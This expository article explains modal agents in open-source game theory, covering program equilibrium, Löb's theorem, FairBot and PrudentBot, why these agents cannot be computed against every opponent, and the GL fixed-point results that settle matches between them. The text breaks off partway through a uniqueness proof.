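# Modal Agents in Provability Logic: Calculating Matches Between Players That Cannot Be Run

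## Background: programs that read each other's code, proof in arithmetic, and Löb's theorem

Modal agents are idealised players in open-source game theory, the study of games between computer programs that can read each other's source code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues introduced them in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) as players whose moves depend on which statements about the opponent can be proved in ordinary arithmetic. The proofs may be of any length, so no program can play as these agents do against every opponent, but a short calculation in logic gives the outcome when two of them meet. The idea combines work in game theory from the 1980s with a branch of logic that goes back to Kurt Gödel's work of 1931.

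### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and each pair lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

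Row gets one point more by defecting, whatever Column does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Yet if both cooperated, each would get 2 points instead of 1.

Howard started from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument for cooperating, which holds that two fully rational players in the same situation will reason alike and so make the same choice. They should therefore cooperate, because each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Howard found this argument unusual and did not try to defend it for people. He replaced the people with programs and, following a suggestion by the game theorist Ken Binmore, let each program read the other's listing before it moved.

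He then imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other once. Five are copies of a program that always defects. The other five are copies of a program that Howard called MIRROR and later writers call CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each constant defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot scores 2 points against each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

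A program can check whether another program's text is identical to its own without storing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard wrote such a program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. To test another program, it checks that the other program's first part matches the quotation and that the rest is that first part repeated in quotation marks. He published a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. Programmers call this trick quining. Logic has a counterpart, and much of what follows relies on it.

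van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept, though Howard himself added a note that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished article of 1984. The name and the formal treatment are due to Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. Let each player *i* submit a program *p*ᵢ, and let *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) be that player's payoff once a computer has run both. The pair (*p*₁, *p*₂) is a program equilibrium if player 1 has no other program *q* with *U*₁(*q*, *p*₂) > *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂), and player 2 likewise has none. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs.

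Two CliqueBots form such an equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviator gets at most 1. Tennenholtz generalised the construction to any finite game. Program equilibria can produce every combination of payoffs that some choice of strategies yields, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to, which is 1 in the game above. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading source code makes cooperation a possible stable outcome but not the only one.

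Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always stop. For richer programming languages, he required every program to produce an action no matter which programs the other players submit. This requirement becomes important when programs reason about each other.

CliqueBot defects even against programs whose code differs only trivially from its own. Howard pointed out that anyone can insert a few extra spaces into his program, adjust the quoted part to match, and obtain a second self-recognising program that defects against the first. Such variants form cliques that cooperate internally but defect against each other because of differences in layout. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, which lets otherwise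 different programs cooperate, but two subroutines that do the same thing with different code would still fail the test. A list of approved opponents also helps a little, but Barasz and colleagues object that the programmer then has to do all the reasoning beforehand.

What matters to a player is what the opponent does, however the opponent's author chose to write it. The obvious way to find out is to run the opponent's program, with one's own program as its input, and see. Against a program that always defects this works well. But suppose both programs do it. Program A starts by simulating B, the simulated B starts by simulating A, that A simulates B again, and no level ever returns an answer. Howard saw this regress and required every program in his tournament to answer within a fixed time. He also considered a program that simulates its opponent for *N* steps and defects if no answer has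 come by then. For any such program there is another with a larger *N* that can forecast its move, and none stands above all the others. (Later designs make mutual simulation finish by having each program act without simulating now and then, at random.)

Sometimes one can instead prove what a program will output without running it, just as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding any particular pair. FairBot, the simplest player built on this idea, cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Its behavior therefore depends on what counts as a proof.

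### Peano Arithmetic and statements about proof

The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is named after Giuseppe Peano, although Pollard (2014), in *A Mathematical Prelude to the Philosophy of Mathematics*, gives much of the credit to Richard Dedekind. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, along with variables and the usual logical symbols. Its axioms define addition and multiplication and include the rules that zero is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. The remaining axioms express induction: if 0 has a property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it.

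A formal proof in PA is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic. A computer can check a proof line by line. "PA proves *p*" means that there is such a list whose last line is *p*.

PA's language refers only to numbers, but numbers can stand for text. A fixed code assigns a number to every string of symbols, including every formula and every proof. A computer can check whether the number *n* codes a proof of the sentence with code *m*, and PA has a formula that expresses this relation. We write □*p* for the sentence "some number codes a PA proof of *p*". Program listings are also strings, and a finished run is a finite sequence of machine states, so the same code turns "program X outputs C when its input is the text of Y" into a sentence about numbers. PA can therefore prove statements about what programs do, including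 programs that search for PA proofs.

The difference between "PA proves *p*" and □*p* is easy to lose. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains, the first is a claim that we make about PA from outside, while □*p* is an arithmetical sentence that can itself appear as a line in a PA proof. Three rules connect them (→ means "implies"):

- If PA proves *p*, then PA proves □*p*.
- PA proves □(*p* → *q*) → (□*p* → □*q*).
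- PA proves □*p* → □□*p*.

The first holds because a proof of *p* is a particular finite object, and PA can verify by calculation that its code has the right form. The second holds because a proof of *p* → *q* followed by a proof of *p*, with *q* added as a last line, is a proof of *q*. The third says that the argument for the first can be carried out inside PA. Proving this takes about a dozen pages of detail, according to the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

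PA cannot prove □*p* → *p* for every *p*, so this cannot be added as a fourth rule. Every such implication is true if the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, which is an assumption of the theory of modal agents. The simplest one that PA cannot prove concerns its own consistency.

Let ⊥ stand for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, and ¬ for "not". A theory is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ is the sentence that says PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. The proof uses the diagonal lemma, the logical counterpart of quining. The lemma states that for any property PA's language can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Applied to unprovability, the lemma gives a sentence *G* that PA proves equivalent to ¬□*G*. If PA proved *G*, it would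 prove □*G* by the first rule, and also ¬□*G*, a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove *G*. The three rules are enough to repeat this reasoning inside PA, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□*G*, and hence ¬□⊥ → *G*. A PA proof of ¬□⊥ would therefore yield a PA proof of *G*, which does not exist if PA is consistent.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if PA does not prove some sentence *p*, PA is consistent. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, it proves no sentence of the form ¬□*p*. For example, PA easily proves that DefectBot, the program that returns D whatever its input, defects. But as Barasz and colleagues note, PA does not prove that it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

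The slightly stronger theory PA+1, which is PA with ¬□⊥ as an extra axiom, can prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. Such a proof, together with the existing proof of DefectBot's defection, would give a proof of ⊥, which the new axiom excludes. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so adding that as an axiom gives a further theory, PA+2. In general, PA+(*n*+1) is PA+*n* with the added axiom that PA+*n* is consistent. Every theory in the sequence is true of the natural numbers if PA is.

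The box □ means "provable in PA" throughout, but it can also express provability in the stronger theories. PA+1 proves *p* exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → *p*, so □(¬□⊥ → *p*) expresses that PA+1 proves *p*. Replacing *p* with ⊥ gives the statement that PA+1 is inconsistent, which simplifies to □□⊥. The axiom added to PA+1 to get PA+2 is therefore ¬□□⊥, and each later axiom has one more box.

### Löb's theorem

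In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence opposite to *G*, one that says of itself that it *is* provable. Is it? Nothing obvious decides the matter, since the sentence would be true if provable and false if not. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a general theorem:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □*p* → *p*, then PA proves *p*.

To prove the theorem, suppose PA proves □*p* → *p*. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *S* that PA proves equivalent to □*S* → *p*, or in words, "if this sentence is provable, then *p*". PA then proves each of the following.

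1. □*S* → □(□*S* → *p*), because *S* implies □*S* → *p*, and the first two rules carry that implication under the box.
2. □*S* → (□□*S* → □*p*), by the second rule again.
3. □*S* → □*p*, because the third rule supplies □□*S* from □*S*.
4. □*S* → *p*, by the assumption that □*p* → *p*.
5. *S*, because line 4 is exactly what *S* is equivalent to.
6. □*S*, by the first rule applied to line 5.
7. *p*, from lines 4 and 6.

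PA proves that Henkin's sentence follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable. Gödel's second theorem is a special case, as Levine remarks. When *p* is ⊥, the implication □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency it would prove ⊥.

Löb's theorem applies only when PA itself proves the implication □*p* → *p*; it is not enough for the implication to be true. PA proves it only for those *p* that it also proves, so for most sentences the theorem shows only that PA cannot prove the implication. The exception that matters for games is a sentence about a program that searches for a proof of that same sentence and acts if it finds one. The implication can then follow from the program's text alone, before anyone has a proof of the sentence, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

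### Programs that halt and programs that do not

A program halts if it eventually stops. The halting problem is to decide, for any given program and input, whether the program will halt, and Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no program solves it. Suppose a program H did. We could then write a program E that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. E loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, E would halt exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

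PA can handle one half of the problem, the case where a program halts. If a program halts, its run is a finite record of some number of steps, *t*. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that whether a program halts with a particular output after *t* steps is decidable, and PA proves the correct answer to every such question. So PA proves every true statement that a given program halts, and every true statement that it halts with a given output.

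When a program runs forever, PA may be unable to prove that it does. For example, a program could search through all PA proofs in order of length and stop if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program never stops, but PA cannot prove this, because the proof would establish PA's own consistency.

A search for a PA proof of any other sentence *p* is lopsided in the same way. It halts exactly when □*p* is true, and while it is running there is no general way to tell whether the proof is long or does not exist. No program can decide, for every sentence *p*, whether PA proves *p*. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because PA proves "program X halts" exactly when X does halt.

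## Modal agents, and why no program can play them against every opponent

A program that searches for proofs of any length may never stop, and then it never makes a move. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by defining their agents as formulas instead of programs. An agent is any formula in the language of PA with one free variable. To find out how agent X plays against agent Y, we substitute the code number of Y for the variable in X. The result, X(Y), is a complete sentence about numbers, so it is either true or false in the standard model of PA, the ordinary natural numbers. X cooperates with Y if the sentence is true and defects if it is false.

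Every match has an outcome under this definition, even if nobody can discover it. For example, an agent could ignore its opponent and cooperate exactly when PA, PA+1, PA+2 and all the later theories are consistent when taken together. If PA is true of the natural numbers, this agent always cooperates, but none of the theories PA+*n* can prove that it does.

Programs count as agents too, because "program X outputs C when given the text of Y" is a formula of the right kind. If the program never outputs anything, the sentence is false, and the program counts as defecting.

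### The formulas of four agents

Modal agents are agents whose actions depend only on what PA can prove about their opponents' actions. The table gives four. [X(Y) = C] stands for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", ⊤ for a trivial truth such as 0 = 0, and ∧ for "and". FB, PB and DB abbreviate FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot.

| Agent | Cooperates with X exactly when | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
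| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □[X(FB) = C] | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB) = C]) | 1 |

FairBot's formula mentions FairBot itself, and the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a formula exists. The second half of PrudentBot's formula expresses that PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot corrects what Barasz and colleagues regard as a fault in FairBot. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 2 points, when it could have got 3 by defecting. PrudentBot also checks whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot too, so PrudentBot defects against it.

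FairBot passes the test only because PrudentBot uses the stronger theory PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, but PA cannot. If both halves of its formula used PA, PrudentBot could not even cooperate with itself. A theory much stronger than PA+1 would also work in the second half, and Barasz and colleagues note that it would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

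### Why every action stands inside a box

The general definition allows an agent X to consult a fixed list of simpler agents *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₙ. X is a modal agent if there is a GL formula φ such that, for every agent Z, PA proves

[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(*Y*₁) = C], …, [Z(*Y*ₙ) = C]),

where ↔ means "exactly when". GL, or Gödel-Löb provability logic, is the propositional logic that states the general laws of □. Its formulas contain variables, the usual connectives and □, but no "for all" or "there is". The formula φ must also be fully modalized, which means that every variable in it stands inside a □. X may therefore act on whether PA proves that Z cooperates, but not directly on whether Z cooperates.

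Without this requirement, some matches would have no definite outcome. Suppose an agent could cooperate exactly when its opponent does. If it played a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fit the two formulas. If it played an agent that cooperates exactly when its opponent defects, no pair of actions would fit. Barasz and colleagues raise the same objection to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's approach, in which strategies depend directly on the opponent's output. Exactly one outcome fits when every variable is inside a box.

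The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) gives an intuitive reason for the boxes. An agent cannot run a world that contains the agent, even if it has that world's source code, so it has to work out the consequences of its actions by abstract reasoning such as proof.

Ranks prevent another kind of circularity, in which two agents' definitions depend on each other. This would happen if PrudentBot tested its opponent against an agent that tested its own opponents against PrudentBot. An agent of rank 0 refers only to itself and its opponent. An agent of rank *k* may also refer to modal agents of rank below *k*, as PrudentBot (rank 1) refers to DefectBot (rank 0). Because ranks are natural numbers, every chain of references to lower-ranked agents ends after finitely many steps.

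### Two FairBots cooperate

When FairBot plays FairBot, each cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give a version for two separately written FairBots, FB₁ and FB₂, which makes the mechanism easier to see. Let A be the sentence "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and B the sentence "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". PA proves each of the following.

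1. □B → A and □A → B. These come straight from the two formulas.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two implications in line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Since PA proves only true sentences, both FairBots cooperate. If they have identical texts, A and B are the same sentence P, and the argument needs only one application of Löb's theorem, to □P → P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this short form in an appendix. Barasz and colleagues call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two agents are the same.

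Most people expect a different result. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when the FairBots have a very large limit on proof length. Without hints, all of them answered wrongly at first. Each FairBot can find a proof before the other's search ends, so the two do not get stuck waiting for each other to move, as one might think. The argument above, with the proof of Löb's theorem written out, is a finite text, and each FairBot finds it, or another proof of the same sentence, by checking possible proofs in order.

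FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates and defects otherwise, so cooperation and defection are not symmetrical. A similar argument for mutual defection would need PA to prove that no proof of the opponent's cooperation exists, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

FairBot is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects against it. If an opponent defects, the sentence "the opponent cooperates with FairBot" is false, so PA does not prove it and FairBot defects too. In the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, two FairBots get 2 points each. A player who replaces their FairBot with an agent that defects against the other FairBot gets 1 point, and a player who switches to an agent that cooperates gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by switching, so two FairBots are in equilibrium, as two CliqueBots are.

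However, FairBots do not need to recognise each other's text. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop paper by the same six people, illustrates this with two versions of CliqueBot. Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee defined his in the language of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other, whereas FairBots written in those two languages would cooperate.

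The two FairBots can use different theories, as long as each theory proves everything PA does. If PA proves A, then so does FB₂'s theory, and FB₂ cooperates. Line 1 therefore still holds with □ meaning provability in PA, and the rest of the proof follows as before. Barasz and colleagues point out that the theories may even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

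A FairBot with a false axiom can be exploited, though. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves 0 = 1 always defects. But the theory with the false axiom proves that this opponent cooperates, so a FairBot that relies on that theory cooperates with it.

### A program for FairBot would solve the halting problem

No program can compute FairBot's action against every opponent from the opponent's text. The proof starts with any program M that takes no input. We can use M to build an opponent Z that ignores the text it receives, runs M, and cooperates if M stops. If M never stops, Z never answers, which counts as defecting.

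- Suppose M stops. Then Z cooperates with FairBot, PA proves that it does, and FairBot cooperates.
- Suppose M never stops. The sentence "Z cooperates with FairBot" is then false. PA proves no false sentences, so it does not prove this one, and FairBot defects.

FairBot therefore cooperates with Z exactly when M stops. If a program could compute FairBot's action against every opponent, we could use it to find out whether M stops by giving it the text of Z. M can be any program, so this would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can do that, so no program can compute FairBot's action against every opponent.

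For PrudentBot, the opponent must be changed so that it defects at once if it receives DefectBot's text. Given any other text, it runs M and cooperates if M stops. PA+1 proves that this opponent defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with it exactly when M stops. CooperateBot and DefectBot are also modal agents, but a one-line program can play either of them against any opponent.

The argument depends on being free to choose any M, so the opponents it uses need not be modal agents. "M stops" can be any statement about a computation, and GL has formulas for only a small part of these. When both players are modal agents with known formulas, a short calculation finds the outcome, which doesn't conflict with Turing's theorem.

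### What a search can still find out

If the opponent always halts, a program can find FairBot's action. It goes through the PA proofs in order until it finds one that the opponent cooperates with FairBot or one that it defects. One of the two must appear, because the opponent's run on FairBot's text is finite and PA proves its result. Running the opponent would give the same answer, usually sooner. Howard and Tennenholtz both allowed only programs that always halt.

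But this does not help with an arbitrary opponent, since no program can recognise which opponents always halt. The opponent Z above halts exactly when M does.

We also cannot build the double search into FairBot without changing the player. A proof that the opponent cooperates would no longer guarantee that the new player cooperates, because the search might first find a proof that the opponent defects. Both proofs could exist only if PA were inconsistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency. So the first line of the proof that two FairBots cooperate would no longer follow from the players' text.

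Whenever FairBot cooperates, PA has a proof that the opponent cooperates, so a program that searches only for such a proof eventually finds it and stops. In the match between two FairBots, for example, two ordinary programs searching this way with unlimited time and memory would both stop and output C. PrudentBot needs two proofs to cooperate, and if both exist, a program that alternates between the two searches finds them.

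The plain search never returns defection. Against DefectBot it runs forever, because there is no proof to find and the program has no rule for stopping. A second search in a stronger theory can settle some of these cases. For example, a program that also searches PA+1 finds a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and can stop. LaVictoire and colleagues state that for any two of the agents defined in their paper, there is some *n* for which PA+*n* settles how they act against each other.

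No single *n* is enough for all opponents, even when one player is fixed. A comment on LaVictoire's online announcement of the results claimed that PA+2 can always decide PrudentBot's action. If so, a program could search PA+2 for a proof of either action and would always finish. That program could solve the halting problem by using the opponents built from M in the last section, which is impossible, so the claim can hold only for a restricted set of opponents.

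### Agents that act on the absence of a proof

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only when certain proofs exist. The definition also allows agents that need a proof to be missing, and for some of these a search may fail to confirm either action. Consider an agent N that cooperates with X exactly when

□[X(N) = C] ∧ ¬□[X(DB) = C].

N cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with N and does not prove that X cooperates with DefectBot. Suppose X cooperates with an opponent whose text is exactly N's and defects against all others. Then N cooperates with X, but a program cannot confirm this by searching for proofs. It finds the proof that X cooperates with N, then searches forever for a proof that X cooperates with DefectBot.

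A cleverer program could handle this opponent, but no program can finish in every case where N cooperates. Suppose an opponent cooperates with everyone except DefectBot. Against DefectBot it runs M, and cooperates if M stops. N cooperates with this opponent exactly when M never stops. If a program finished whenever N cooperates, we could run it alongside M, and one of the two would always stop, so we could always find out whether M stops. Similarly, no program can finish in every case where N defects. Suppose another opponent defects against DefectBot and runs M against everyone else, cooperating if M stops. N defects against this opponent exactly when M never stops, so the same argument applies.

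A program can still guess N's action against X, changing its guess at most twice and ending on the correct one. It starts with D and switches to C if it finds a proof that X cooperates with N. If it finds a proof that X cooperates with DefectBot, it guesses D from then on. However, there is no general way to tell whether a guess is the last.

The same method works for every modal agent. Because all variables stand inside boxes, the agent's formula combines a fixed number *m* of statements of the form "PA proves X", joined by "and", "or" and "not". (Only the outermost boxes count towards *m*.) The program treats each statement as false until it finds a proof, and as true from then on. Each statement's value changes at most once, so the guess changes at most *m* times against any opponent. Agents in the broad sense can be any formula of arithmetic, so this bound isn't guaranteed for them.

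### What a halting oracle would add

A halting oracle is an imagined device that determines, for any ordinary program, whether it ever stops. With one, a modal agent could always make its move. To find out whether PA proves *p*, the agent would write a program that searches for a proof of *p* and stops when it finds one, then use the oracle to check whether that program stops. FairBot would need to use the oracle once per match, and PrudentBot and N at most twice.

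Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, had already proposed agents that use the oracle "only as a provability oracle". UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a proposed account of how an agent should choose when other parts of the world can predict its choice. Slepnev's agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take action *a*, the payoff is *u*", and takes the action with the highest payoff it finds. An earlier version searched for proofs up to a fixed length, and Slepnev objected that nothing in the description of the world determines that length. With the oracle, the agent needs no length limit and takes the action that its theory proves best, if there is one.

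An agent cannot use the oracle to look up the move of an opponent that also has an oracle directly. The oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs, and Turing's argument applies again one level up, so no program with this oracle can decide which programs with this oracle halt. The agent can still use the oracle to check whether PA *proves* a statement about such an opponent. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that arithmetic can express statements about the outputs of programs with an oracle much as it does for ordinary programs. Checking a PA proof of such a statement is an ordinary computation, so the oracle can tell whether a search for that proof would stop.

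PA can prove less about programs with an oracle than about ordinary ones. Given an oracle, FairBot always halts, and it defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it defects. So waiting for a PA proof of one action or the other always works against ordinary programs that halt, but can fail against programs that use an oracle to halt.

The tutorial also shows how to turn a program of this kind into a GL formula. In its first example, a world program returns a payoff of 10 if an agent takes action *a*₁ and 5 if it takes *a*₂. The agent takes *a*₁ if PA proves "if I take *a*₁, the payoff is 10", and otherwise takes *a*₂. Let *p* stand for "the agent takes *a*₁" and *q* for "the payoff is 10". From the source code of the two programs, PA proves *p* ↔ □(*p* → *q*) and *q* ↔ *p*. Substituting *p* for *q* gives *p* ↔ □(*p* → *p*). Since *p* → *p* is provable by logic alone, the agent takes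 *a*₁ and gets 10. In the world's formula *q* ↔ *p*, the action *p* is outside any box because the world can run the agent to find its action, whereas the agent must rely on proofs about the world.

We can find the action in this example from the formulas, without an oracle. We need the oracle to explain how an agent could act when a search would never end.

### From algorithms to formulas

Barasz and colleagues have two kinds of player in mind, algorithms and formulas. The algorithms could be programmed, though they would usually be very slow. But proofs about algorithms that call on each other depend on careful limits on proof length. The team therefore proves its theorems for formulas instead, which it openly calls a "bait-and-switch". It defends the switch by arguing that its tools, including Löb's theorem, have versions for proofs of limited length, and claims that with suitable parameters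 all the theorems also hold for limited agents.

The paper also says that the algorithms it discusses halt on all inputs. This is true of programs that give up after a fixed length of proof, but not of the unlimited FairBot. The paper prints FairBot as a short program that returns C if PA has the required proof and D otherwise, but an ordinary computer cannot always determine that no such proof exists.

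The workshop version is more explicit about this. In it, LaVictoire and colleagues call the agents "computationally intractable", have them consult an oracle about what is provable, and describe the unlimited computing power as mainly "a conceptual simplification". But "intractable" is too mild, because it usually describes problems that a program could solve given an impractical amount of time, and no program can play FairBot against every opponent, however long it runs.

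In 2016, Critch called modal agents "non-computable logical entities" and wrote that they are impossible to run on a physical computer. The halting argument supports this description for agents such as FairBot and PrudentBot when they must answer every opponent. Some individual matches can still be computed, since a plain search between two FairBots ends in principle. In Critch's view, the 2014 papers had also left open whether similar agents with limited resources exist. He proved that limited FairBots cooperate, but wrote only that limited counterparts of the other modal agents were likely to exist.

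## Theorems: a match between two modal agents depends only on their formulas

In a match between modal agents X and Y, "X cooperates with Y" is equivalent to a GL formula about Y's actions, and "Y cooperates with X" to one about X's. The match is therefore a pair of equations between sentences, with the unknowns inside boxes. Logicians proved in the 1970s that such equations always have a solution, that all solutions are equivalent, and that a program can find one. Barasz and colleagues used these results to show that the two agents' formulas determine the outcome, whatever else their source code contains.

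### The axioms and rules of GL

*Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda, 2026) defines GL as the smallest set of formulas that meets five conditions, in which *p* and *q* stand for any formulas.

- GL contains every tautology of propositional logic.
- GL contains □(*p* → *q*) → (□*p* → □*q*).
- GL contains □(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*, known as Löb's axiom.
- If GL contains *p* and *p* → *q*, then it contains *q*.
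- If GL contains *p*, then it contains □*p*.

"GL proves *p*" means that *p* belongs to this set. Löb's axiom is Löb's theorem written as a single formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which did not discuss arithmetic.

PA also proves □*p* → □□*p*. The list does not include this because it follows from the rest. Let *r* stand for *p* ∧ □*p*. GL then proves each of the following.

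1. *p* → (□*r* → *r*), because a proof of *r* gives a proof of *p*, and *p* together with □*p* is *r*.
2. □*p* → □(□*r* → *r*), by putting line 1 in a box and distributing the box over the arrow.
3. □*p* → □*r*, by Löb's axiom.
4. □*p* → □□*p*, because *r* implies □*p*.

Like PA, GL does not prove □*p* → *p* for every *p*.

### What GL shows about PA

We turn a GL formula into a sentence of arithmetic by replacing each variable with an arithmetical sentence and reading □ as provability in PA. By the soundness theorem, if GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence obtained from it this way. We prove the theorem by checking the five conditions one at a time. PA proves all tautologies, obeys the same two rules, and proves every instance of the two axioms with boxes. For Löb's axiom, this means carrying out the proof of Löb's theorem inside PA.

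In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that GL proves a formula if PA proves every sentence obtained from it. GL therefore contains every general law of provability in PA that its language can express. GL does not prove □*p* ∨ □¬*p* (∨ means "or"), for example, so there is an arithmetical sentence S for which PA does not prove □S ∨ □¬S. PA therefore proves neither S nor its negation, since it could derive □S ∨ □¬S from a proof of either.

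Solovay's proof starts from a formula that GL does not prove and finds a finite tree of "worlds" on which the formula fails. It then uses self-reference to construct arithmetical sentences that imitate the tree. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) gives a later proof that avoids the self-referential sentences, and Becker and Sierra Miranda, also writing later, replace the tree with a record of a failed search for a GL proof. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, report a complete proof of Solovay's theorem in Lean 4, a system in which a computer checks every step. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof.

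The theorems about modal agents need only soundness, but Solovay's converse lets a program determine whether PA proves the outcome of a match, once we have a closed formula for that outcome. A closed formula has no variables to replace, so it corresponds to just one arithmetical sentence, and PA proves that sentence exactly when GL proves the formula. A program can decide whether GL proves any given formula, although no program can do the same for arithmetical sentences and PA.

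The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by de Jongh and others that extends Solovay's theorem from PA to many weaker and stronger theories. These theories must contain a modest amount of induction and exponentiation, and must not prove any false sentence of the form "some number passes this simple check". GL describes provability equally well in all of them, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

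### Equations with exactly one solution

In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed point theorem. Suppose every *p* in a formula φ(*p*) stands inside a box. Then there is a formula ψ that does not contain *p*, uses no variables beyond the others in φ, and satisfies

GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

The formula ψ is a fixed point of φ. If *p* is φ's only variable, ψ is a closed formula. By the uniqueness theorem, GL proves that any two fixed points of φ are equivalent, so anyone who guesses a solution and verifies it doesn't need to look for others.

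The equation *p* ↔ □*p* describes Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability. GL proves ⊤, so it proves □⊤, and therefore ⊤ ↔ □⊤. Since ⊤ is a solution, every solution is equivalent to ⊤.

The equation *p* ↔ □¬*p* also describes a match between a contrary agent and a copy of itself. The contrary agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against it, and *p* is the sentence "the contrary agent cooperates with its copy". We can solve this equation without guessing.

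1. *p* → □¬*p*, from the equation.
2. *p* → □*p*. If *p* holds, then □¬*p* holds, and so does □□¬*p*. Since □¬*p* is equivalent to *p*, this gives □*p*.
3. *p* → □⊥, because proofs of *p* and ¬*p* together yield a proof of ⊥.
4. □⊥ → *p*, because a proof of ⊥ yields a proof of ¬*p*, and □¬*p* is equivalent to *p*.

So any solution is equivalent to □⊥. And □⊥ is a solution if GL proves □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because ⊥ implies everything. The right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom with ⊥ in place of *p*, since ¬□⊥ is another way to write □⊥ → ⊥. Both copies therefore cooperate exactly if PA is inconsistent. We assume throughout that PA's axioms are true, so PA is consistent and both copies defect.

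A sentence such as "X cooperates with Y" is not itself a GL formula, because it contains code numbers and other details of arithmetic. We therefore need uniqueness for arithmetical sentences as well. Löb's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose PA proves A ↔ φ(A) and B ↔ φ(B), where A and B are any two sentences of arithmetic. Now reason inside PA. If there is a proof that A and B are equivalent, then φ(A) and φ(B) are equivalent too, because φ mentions A and B only inside boxes, where provably equivalent sentences are interchangeable. By the two equations, A and B are then equivalent. PA has thus proved

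□(A ↔ B) → (A ↔ B),

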